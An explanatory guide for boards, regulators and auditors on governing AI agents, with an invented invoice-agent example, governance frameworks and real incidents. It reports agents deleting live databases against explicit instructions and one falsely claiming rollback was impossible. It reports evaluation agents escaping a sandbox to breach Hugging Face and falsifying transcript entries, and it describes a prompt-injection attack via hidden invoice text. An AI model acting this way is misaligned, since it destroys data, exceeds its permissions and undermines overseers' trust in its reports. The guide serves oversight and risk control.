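# Governing AI agents inside organisations: a guide for boards, regulators and auditors

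## What is an agentic AI system, and what does governing one mean?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through tools to reach a goal someone has set. An agentic AI system is one or more agents together with their tools, memory, instructions, controls and logs. Organisations use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. KPMG figures cited in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) put deployment at about 11% of organisations in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. Governing such a system means deciding what it may do and being able to show afterwards what it did and who is accountable for it.

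There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and instead describes features that most definitions share, namely some ability to plan, decide and act independently over several steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a more precise test. It defines an agent as a system that runs a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Under this test, a system without a loop is not an agent. The test is useful to a board because an engineer can apply it by looking at how the system runs, whatever the vendor calls the product.

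Chess engines and self-driving cars also run loops, but the newer agents are general-purpose because they are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. Words like "plan" and "decide" are shorthand here. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces the sort of output people associate with planning, without implying that it understands or intends anything.

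### The parts of an agent

An invented example, the invoice agent, makes the parts easier to see. A company that receives 40,000 supplier invoices a month uses it in the accounts department. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to the purchase order and the delivery record, and pays it or refers it to a person. Suppose an invoice arrives for 40 office chairs at £150 each, £6,000 in all. The company ordered 40 chairs, but the warehouse recorded the arrival of only 38.

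IMDA divides an agent into eight parts, and processing the invoice for the chairs involves all of them. The model reads the invoice and does the reasoning. The instructions, written in ordinary language, set out the agent's role and limits, which here are to pay when the three documents agree and refer the rest. The memory holds information from earlier work, perhaps a note that this supplier often ships in two lots. Planning is the model's ability to turn the goal into a series of steps, which here are to extract the quantities, look up the order, look up the delivery and compare them. Tools are the functions through which the agent reaches other systems. The invoice agent has four, which search orders, search warehouse records, make payments and open referrals. Protocols are the standard formats for those exchanges, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools.

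The agent now finds that two of the invoiced chairs have not arrived. A conventional program would stop here or follow whatever branch its programmer wrote for mismatches. The agent could choose to refer the invoice, pay £5,700 for the chairs that came, or search its records for a message promising the other two next week. Its instructions point to referral, but the model has to interpret them, and a note in memory about split shipments might affect how it does so.

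The seventh part, controls, narrows those options. An access control can stop the agent from editing warehouse records, so it cannot close the gap by changing 38 to 40. A guardrail, which is a check on what goes into or comes out of the agent, can compare a proposed payment with the order before the money leaves. A human approval step holds the payment until someone signs. The eighth part, logging and monitoring, keeps the trace, which is the step-by-step record of what the agent received, decided and did in one task.

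The model in an AI agent only produces output, usually text. A surrounding program, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. An instruction to the model therefore works only if the model follows it, whereas a block in the harness or in the payment system applies regardless of what the model writes.

### Action-space and autonomy

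How much damage an agent could do is a separate question from how autonomous it is, though people often confuse the two. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, fixed by its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far an agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, without a person's approval.

An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with two versions of a software engineering agent. One has high autonomy but a small action-space, because it may search and read any file while diagnosing a fault but can't change anything. The other has a larger action-space but less autonomy, because it can browse the web and modify files but must either get a person's approval for each step or follow a fixed procedure. A permission list can also understate an agent's action-space. A computer-use agent, which operates a screen and browser as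 a person would, may have only one tool on its list, but that tool lets it do almost anything a person could do at the keyboard.

An agent's autonomy is limited by definition, because someone else sets its goal. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The company sets the goal of paying what it owes and no more, and the agent decides how to establish what it owes for the 38 chairs.

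How much it has handed over depends on the instructions (a detailed procedure leaves less to the model than "use your judgement") and on how closely people are involved. IMDA gives four levels of involvement:

| Level | What the person does | The invented invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves each lookup and each payment |
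| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent matches documents alone; a clerk approves every payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps and deals with failures | The agent pays invoices that match; a clerk decides mismatches and payments above a fixed amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the task, but may audit it later | The agent settles mismatches too; a reviewer samples the traces afterwards |

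The invoice agent normally runs at "agent operates, human approves", which saves staff time. If a clerk needed two minutes to approve each payment, approving all 40,000 would take more than 1,300 hours a month, the working time of eight or nine people. Saving those hours means that most payments leave the company before anyone has looked at them.

These levels adapt a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which Feng and colleagues based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. IMDA's version has no separate level for the consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it leads the work. The idea is much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues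 add that autonomy is a design choice, which is probably the point a board should take from their work. A developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent that asks before every payment or one that never asks. A better model may make it reasonable to grant more autonomy, but someone still has to decide to do so.

### Agents in combination, and the companies behind them

A system can contain several agents, and IMDA describes three simple ways to arrange them. In a sequence, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. For example, one agent reads invoices, another matches them, and another pays them. Under a supervisor, a coordinating agent calls on specialist agents as needed. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Dividing the work also lets the company divide the permissions, so that the agent that reads outside documents can't access the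 bank account.

Few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions in mid-2026, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Where a system had several agents, a router typically passed each request to a specialist agent, and often only one was active at a time. Coding tools were the exception and already started worker agents in parallel. The sample was small and the field moves quickly, so the findings may not hold elsewhere or for long.

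A single agent usually involves several companies. A model developer trains the model. A platform provider offers the environment for building and running agents, and a system provider makes the product itself, in this case an invoice agent. Tooling providers supply connections to other services. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work, and the end users are the people who work with it, such as the clerks who receive referrals. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a company that builds its own invoice agent is both system provider and deployer. "Provider" alone means an organisation that develops and supplies an AI system.

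Sources use the same terms for different roles, which can mislead readers who compare them. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the business in the middle that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and "user" for the organisation that the EU's AI Act calls the deployer. They also include the recipient, a role most diagrams leave out, who experiences the agent's action but had no part in producing it. The chair supplier is a recipient, and it may never learn that an agent decided whether to pay it.

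No one in this chain sees all of it. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how others will use it. The company with the invoices knows exactly how it will use the agent, but may not know about weaknesses the developer found long before. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only from the combination of parts and appear when the agent starts work, so sharing more documents would not fully close the gap.

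### Why the rules for software and for staff both fall short

People trust ordinary software because it behaves consistently. AUASB (2021), Australia's standard-setter for auditing, lists among the benefits of IT that it can "consistently apply predefined business rules" to large volumes of transactions. That assumption is weaker for an agent, because its path through a task can change with the wording of a document or the contents of its memory. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, which they argue tacitly assumes that systems have clear bounds at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. Their opening example is a vending machine that the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude to run in 2025. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better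 in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a games console. Models have improved a great deal since, so the losses are a poor guide to current agents, but the example still suggests that an agent that does well in one workplace may do badly in another.

Treating the agent as a member of staff works better. Reid and colleagues think that several established controls carry over well: giving each role the minimum permissions, separating the person who initiates a payment from the one who approves it, and keeping an audit trail. But if an agent misreads delivery notes, every copy of it has the same flaw, and the copies can repeat the error faster than anyone can step in. A clerk's mistake is limited to one person's work, and a colleague may notice it. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent. Asking an agent for an explanation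 is also less useful than asking a person, since, as Reed and colleagues note, an LLM will produce a plausible account of its reasoning that need not match how it reached the result. Company structure makes the problem worse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that in many firms IT and engineering govern AI while human resources, legal and compliance govern people, so no department is clearly responsible for an agent that does a person's work.

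### What a governance framework is, and who does what in it

A governance framework is the set of decisions, roles, controls, evidence and corrections an organisation uses to direct its agents and take responsibility for them. For the invoice agent, the decisions include whether software should pay suppliers at all, and how large a mistaken payment the company can tolerate. The roles assign each duty to a named person. A control is any measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted action, such as a payment limit or a monthly search for duplicate payments. Evidence means traces, test results and records of how reviewers handled the cases referred to them. Correction means recovering the money, changing the agent or switching it off when the evidence shows a problem. Reed and colleagues found much the same cycle in the four regulatory systems they studied, from identifying risks through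 safeguards and monitoring to repair.

The usual map of the roles is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, or the IIA. At the top is the board, the highest body charged with governance. It answers to shareholders and other stakeholders, and it sets the risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk it has decided to accept. It delegates the running of the organisation to management. The three lines then divide the duties below the board:

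- The first line runs the activity and owns its risks. For the invoice agent this is the accounts department and the engineers who maintain the agent.
- The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance or information security, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge it.
- The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the other two are working and reports to the board.

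The lines are roles and need not match departments. The IIA says second-line specialists are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their work is part of management's job. Internal audit's independence distinguishes it from the other lines. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, the current version of the model dates from July 8, 2026, and its primary audience is the board. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary from an accounting firm, reports that the revision kept the core structure.

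Assurance is evidence-based confidence, given to someone who relies on it, that a stated claim is true. The claim must be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. "In March the invoice agent paid no invoice without a matching order and delivery record" is specific enough, but "The invoice agent is safe" is not. An audit is a systematic examination against stated criteria by someone independent of the work examined. Internal auditors belong to the organisation's own audit function, even where an outside firm staffs it, and they may give advice as well as assurance. External auditors come from outside the organisation and often report to people outside it. Their most familiar task is giving an opinion on the financial statements, which include the invoice agent's payments.

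Even before organisations used AI agents, a good audit could not provide certainty. ICPAK's *Understanding the Entity, Its Accounting Systems and Controls, Its Risks*, guidance from Kenya's accountancy body, explains that financial auditors can give reasonable but not absolute assurance, because they test samples, managers can override controls or collude, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

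A regulator is a public body that sets requirements for organisations, checks whether they comply and acts when they do not. For example, Britain's Financial Reporting Council sets auditing and ethical standards and monitors and enforces audit quality, according to its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330* (2022). Regulators generally hold the organisation responsible, and the organisation acts through its people. Reed and colleagues point out that holding the organisation responsible works without difficulty only while those people control the processes they answer for.

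## How do agents fail inside organisations?

Agents fail mostly in familiar ways. IMDA points out that they inherit the vulnerabilities of ordinary software and the known faults of language models, such as stating invented facts with confidence. But agents also act on their mistakes. If the hypothetical invoice agent misreads a delivery note, it pays the supplier, whereas a chatbot would give the wrong answer to a clerk, who may notice the error.

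IMDA sorts the harmful results into five types:

| Type of failure | What happens | The invented invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous action | The agent does something incorrect | Pays for 40 chairs when 38 arrived |
| Unauthorised action | The agent exceeds its permitted scope, for example by skipping a required approval | Splits a large payment in two so that neither half needs a clerk's approval |
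| Biased or unfair action | The agent's actions lead to unfair outcomes for some groups | Refers small suppliers' invoices more often, so they wait longer for their money |
| Data breach | The agent exposes or wrongly changes sensitive data | Puts one supplier's bank details in a payment note to another |
| Disruption of connected systems | The agent damages or overloads other systems | Repeats a failed lookup until the warehouse database stops responding |

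These types describe only the result of a failure. To prevent a repeat, an organisation also needs to know the mechanism, and several mechanisms could produce the same wrong payment.

An agent may fail because its model misinterprets what people wanted. An invoice agent told to clear the backlog by Friday might pay doubtful invoices, because paying them removes them from the backlog. An agent's plan can also start out sound but drift from its purpose during a long task.

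An agent can also plan correctly but get the tool call wrong. IMDA lists agents that call tools that don't exist, choose the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. The harness will normally reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist. But if the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and pays the wrong one, the call is technically valid, so the harness will normally accept it.

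In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads, to get the agent to follow them. A fraudster could add a line in white type to a PDF invoice, with new bank details and a request to pay at once. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but the model receives it as text, along with its real instructions and the rest of the page, and may act on it. The invoice agent has to read outsiders' documents to do its job, so the company can't restrict it to trusted material.

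Unfair treatment is harder to spot, because each action can look reasonable on its own. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe how a biased search result can shape an agent's later tool calls until nobody can trace the outcome to one component. They also imagine a financial agent that maximises efficiency and unintentionally treats rich and vulnerable customers differently. They want organisations to count such outcomes as breaches, which means deciding beforehand what the agent may do and what counts as harm. Their paper is based on a workshop of 30 experts, so its findings are informed judgement rather than measurements.

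### How small errors add up

Most tasks take an agent many steps, so a small error rate at each step becomes a much larger one for the whole task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, all 20 succeed with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 95% per step the figure drops to 36%, and at 99.9% it rises to 98%. Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent takes 20 steps per invoice and gets each one right 99% of the time. About 7,300 of its 40,000 monthly invoices would contain at least one error. For 99% of invoices to be error-free, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

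Real failures are rarely independent. A blurred scan may cause errors at several steps for the same invoice, so the errors fall on fewer invoices. With 99% reliability at each of 20 steps, between 80% and 99% of runs are error-free, however the failures are related. The calculation also doesn't account for the chance that an agent catches an earlier error, for example by checking its result against the purchase order, or for the many errors that don't matter.

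Other errors grow as the task goes on. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure, and later steps reorder far too much or too little as a result. With the office chairs, suppose the agent reads the warehouse's figure of 38 as 40. Every later step then works correctly, the three documents appear to match, and the company pays £300 too much. Someone who tested only the later steps would miss the error.

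### When several agents interact

Dividing work among agents creates failures that a single agent would not produce. Agents on the same task may interpret the goal differently, which IMDA calls miscoordination. If one agent takes "settled" to mean matched and another takes it to mean paid, an invoice can go unpaid while both report success. Agents can also have conflicting goals. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly, and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Even when both follow their instructions, the first can promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks.

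Pricing agents at rival firms may track each other's prices and settle on higher ones, even if the firms have had no contact and nobody told the agents to collude. According to IMDA, researchers have studied this behaviour in pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models. A board would struggle to detect such collusion, because the company's own records might contain only sensible responses to market prices.

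Agents can also multiply without central management, until the organisation loses track of where they came from and whether the old ones still work with the new. IMDA calls this agent sprawl. Forgotten agents may still hold working passwords.

Testing each agent separately will miss many of these problems because, as Jenkins and colleagues note, agents behave differently when chained together than when evaluated alone. They also warn of cascades, in which one agent's failure causes failures in the agents that depend on it. IMDA treats as unsettled how far these risks are new rather than more of the old kind.

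### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent acted during a freeze on all changes and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data manually, so the loss was smaller than it first appeared. Replit lacked a control separating the development database from the live one. It added this afterwards, along with better recovery tools and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

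PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, lost its database in a similar way in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before they go live. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

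Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that Railway let a single call erase a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the access token was broad enough to reach production from staging. Fixing any one of these would probably have prevented or limited the loss. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* notes that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but cautions that some details come from the agent's own explanation.

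In both cases, the agent had a written rule against what it did, but nothing outside the model enforced the rule. The same kind of loss can happen outside software companies. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* describes a postponed premiere and hundreds of days of lost production work.

### An accounting agent in a loop

In the documented case closest to the invoice agent, the agent did damage by repeatedly retrying a failed task, not by deleting data. A global financial services company had given it read and write access to its billing databases to reconcile anomalies in the ledger. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent met a corrupted value in one record, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls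 to software services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

The company needed a limit on total calls or spending that would stop the agent and pass the record to a person. A limit on individual charges would not have helped, because each call cost only about $3. Churchill writes for a vendor and relies on press coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, so the details are third-hand.

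### A disputed cause at Amazon

People can disagree about whether an agent failed at all. In December 2025 a customer-facing system in Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Kiro normally needed approval from two people, but according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions. Amazon rejected this account and, in a reply quoted by the software company Docker, blamed "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI".

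Both descriptions could be true. An agent can take a destructive action because someone gave it too much access. But a company that classifies the event as user error will not count it as an AI incident.

An agent can also do damage by giving bad advice, without changing anything itself. Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in early 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links the crashes to inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon responded by adding human review.

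### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest documented failure happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test environment was meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that they obtained production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by investigators from the research organisation METR and from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

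OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were communicating through a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline and fixed several weaknesses, and the cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The events that led to the Hugging Face incident began the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board at the time. Some of the detection had worked, but no rule required anyone to stop the work and report the finding upwards.

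Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, while following up an alert about other activity.

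Two more controls were missing. Many workloads shared one credential for the internal service, and the agents used that credential to set up their first message board without breaking into anything. OpenAI also monitored its agents' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work, and much less in research. By its own estimate, made with hindsight, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

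The task itself contributed. The benchmark has 898 problems, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of those may be impossible. They make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the board. Organisations also set impossible tasks, usually by accident. If the hypothetical invoice agent must clear every invoice and some have no matching order, it needs a permitted way to give up, such as a referral that doesn't count against it.

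METR found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, yet over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined also contained falsified entries, all small in scale. OpenAI maintains that no attempt at falsification it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. An auditor who plans to rely on traces should therefore ask whether the agent could have altered them.

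METR's team spent six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded. The models were running without the protections OpenAI applies to its products, so the case is a poor guide to how often an office agent would behave like this. However, shared credentials and alerts that reach only the on-call desk are fairly common in other organisations.

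### How often agents fail

Nobody knows how often agents fail. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports on an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Eight in ten said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. IBM's definition of an incident includes data exposures, AI-driven decision errors and AI security breaches as well as agent failures. Only 35% of respondents said they were running agentic AI in production, so more than half of the executives who reported an incident must have come from organisations without agents in production at the time. IBM also sells AI systems and tools for governing them, so it benefits when executives worry about governance. Only 40% of the organisations with such an incident changed an AI governance policy or framework in response,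 which may matter more to boards than the number of incidents reported.

Other sources collect individual cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells security products for AI agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The OECD's monitor uses AI to help label its entries. Its entry on PocketOS attributes the harm to the agent's decision, whereas Crane stressed the missing safeguards around the agent. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants those companies to log them systematically.

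None of these counts can be turned into a failure rate, because the number of uses is missing. If Cyera's 188 cases came from a million tasks, agents caused damage about once in 5,300 tasks; if they came from a billion, about once in 5.3 million. The number of failures is also uncertain, since companies have reasons not to report them and many small errors go unnoticed. Even a rising count would not prove that agents were becoming less reliable, because deployment has been growing quickly, as the KPMG figures show.

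An organisation can calculate an error rate for its own agents because it can count their tasks. If a company's agents process 40,000 invoices in a month and it finds 12 wrong payments, the observed error rate is 0.03%. The true rate may be higher, since some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

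## What do the published governance frameworks ask for?

Governments, standard-setters and professional bodies have published frameworks to help companies decide which controls to add to their AI agents and who should run those controls. Nearly all the frameworks are voluntary. They are written for different readers, from engineers to company directors and bank examiners, so a board that adopts one will probably still need parts of another.

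### Singapore's framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, announced the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at the World Economic Forum on January 22, 2026. Her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance for organisations that build their own agents or buy them. The framework sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and many of its recommendations cover only what organisations "should consider".

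IMDA divides its advice into four dimensions:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront. The organisation decides whether the task suits an agent at all, then limits what the agent can reach and do.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable. The organisation divides duties among its own teams and its suppliers, and people approve the significant steps.
- Implement technical controls and processes. Engineers build in controls, test the agent, release it gradually and keep monitoring it.
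- Enable end-user responsibility. Users learn what the agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong, and they keep the skills to do the work without it.

For the risk assessment, IMDA lists five factors that affect how severe a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is. A failure by the hypothetical invoice agent could be severe, because payments leave little room for error, the agent can see suppliers' bank details, and money sent to a fraudster may never come back. The likelihood is harder to judge, because the agent follows a fixed procedure but reads documents from outsiders. IMDA gives no weights or cut-off score, so two companies could assess the same agent and disagree about whether to deploy it.

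The case study from GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, describes a gradual release. In October 2025 GovTech gave coding agents only to its own employees. It kept the agents away from critical systems and didn't let them connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. During that phase, it built central logging and a list of approved connections. It is now extending the agents to developers in other agencies, and contractors will follow.

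IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after comments from more than 60 companies. It covers risks from several agents interacting, and treats a system's complexity and its reliance on outside vendors as risk factors. It also expands the advice on automation bias and the loss of staff skills. Perhaps the most useful addition for a company that buys its agent is the guidance on change management. Refining a prompt may need only a light review, but a new model or more autonomy may need a full governance review. If the invoice agent's vendor replaces the underlying model overnight, the company should treat that as a material change even though its accounts staff changed nothing.

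IMDA suggests dividing duties within an organisation among four groups. Leaders, including board members, set the goals for using agents, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the route for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Security teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

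None of these groups is internal audit. IMDA recommends regular audits and complete audit trails, but its illustration does not assign the auditing to anyone. A case study from PwC Singapore adds a technology risk team that advises on controls, which resembles the second line in the Three Lines Model. An organisation that follows the illustration would still have to add internal audit, the third line.

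### ISO/IEC 42001 and the American work

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation sets objectives for AI and checks whether it meets them. The standard requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, run internal audits, have top management review the results and correct the problems it finds. The organisation can then ask an outside body to certify the system. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and doesn't show that a particular agent works correctly, so a certified company's invoice agent could still pay the wrong supplier.

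The full text of this ISO standard is not openly accessible, so *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) relies mainly on official summaries of it and other ISO standards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (identify the context and the risks), measure those risks, and manage them. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, point out that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework prescribes a unified model for governing agents while they run. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, consider the NIST framework too general for agents because it has no measures for problems such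 as an agent drifting from its plan. They warn that oversight without such measures risks becoming "checklist-driven rather than evidence-based".

NIST began to fill the gap in February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which sets out three strands of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the accompanying listening sessions were for finance, health care and education. Several documents followed in the autumn, but they use the term "super intelligence" (SI) where most other sources write "AI", so a search for NIST's guidance on AI agents may miss them.

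The most concrete framework is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations shortly before the Hugging Face breach.

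The remaining documents are less finished. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. NIST (2026) has also drafted a taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, which is open for comment until December 18. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. A company that buys an invoice agent needs to settle these responsibilities before an incident, and for now it has to do so by contract.

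### Frameworks for bank examiners and directors

The OCC, which regulates national banks in the United States, has since issued a guide for its examiners on banks' use of AI, including agents that handle payments or credit decisions. The guide has 16 components, including one on internal audit and one on auditability. It also contains illustrative risk tiers for agents. Because the guide is written for examiners, banks can use it to anticipate the questions they will face, which gives it more practical weight than most voluntary guidance.

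*Governance in the age of agentic AI*, a 2026 white paper from the Governance Institute of Australia, is mainly for directors. It includes a readiness checklist and questions for boards, and discusses how a director could show that an agent's actions were reasonable, lawful and in line with what the organisation intended. Showing that the actions matched the intention is demanding, because a director would need evidence of both. The paper's sponsors include a seller of governance software, a consultancy and the law firm that supplied the board questions.

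The Governance Institute of Australia also describes agents as able to set goals independently, whereas Reed and colleagues say the human user sets them. The difference matters for accountability because a director who accepts the institute's description might conclude that nobody in the company chose the agent's goal.

### Connecting rules to actions

Two research proposals address questions that the official frameworks leave open. Koch and Wellbrock reviewed 24 sources and found the same gap repeatedly. A governance document may require a person to approve large payments without identifying the point at which software can hold a payment back, or the record that would later prove the approval came first. They separate four layers of work:

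- Evaluation establishes what happened.
- Governance defines what should happen.
- Orchestration determines what may happen now, through the software that coordinates the agent's tools, permissions and approvals.
- Assurance establishes how to prove afterwards that the controls worked.

Each layer can fail while the others appear to work. In one example, a purchasing agent uses an outdated supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier the company hasn't approved. The task appears complete and the rule existed, but nothing checked the order against the approved list when it was sent. In another, the agent waits for the required approval, but the record doesn't show who gave it. A control can also be too broad and block an emergency purchase that should have gone through an exception process.

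Koch and Wellbrock ask four yes-or-no questions to decide whether a rule should be enforced live or checked afterwards. Can the system observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for software to apply? Is there time to intervene without defeating the task? Could someone reconstruct the event afterwards from the records? If the first three answers are all yes, the rule is a candidate for live enforcement. If any of those is no but the fourth is yes, the organisation should rely mainly on later checks.

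"A clerk approves every payment above £10,000" passes the test easily. "The invoice agent treats small suppliers fairly" fails on D because people disagree about what fairness requires, so it needs human judgement and periodic audits. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that assigning a rule still involves judgement, and they want researchers to check whether different people assign rules the same way.

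They also propose a minimum record for any risky action that changes something outside the agent. For an invoice payment, it would contain:

- the agent's identity and the limits of its authority
- the version of the payment rule that applied, and the decision under it
- the order and delivery data as they stood at that moment
- the exact payment the agent proposed
- any human approval or exception
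- the bank's transaction number
- a link to the full trace

If a company can't produce this for a sample of payments, an auditor has good reason to doubt its claims about control.

### Who really had the authority?

A complete approval record can still name someone who did not really make the decision. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that an organisation represents authority in five places: its social structure, its business vocabulary, its written processes, its software permissions and the real-world facts its decisions affect. Different teams maintain these, and they become inconsistent over time.

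Shariff's example is a consumer goods company in which a regional director must approve discounts above 10%. Sales staff still take difficult cases to the previous director, who has changed jobs. Sales and finance calculate the percentage from different prices, so they disagree about which discounts exceed 10%. Urgent deals get verbal approval first and a system entry later, and the software still lists the previous director. Experienced staff can work around these problems, but an agent configured from the software's permissions cannot, because nobody has written the workarounds down.

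Shariff proposes recording each grant of authority as six elements. Five are conventional: who may act, what they may do, to what, within which limits and on what basis. The sixth, which Shariff calls the DNA-Coefficient, measures how far practice diverges from the documents. A company would estimate it by comparing a year of recorded approvals with the email trail, mapping who communicates with whom, and asking staff whom they would consult on a borderline case.

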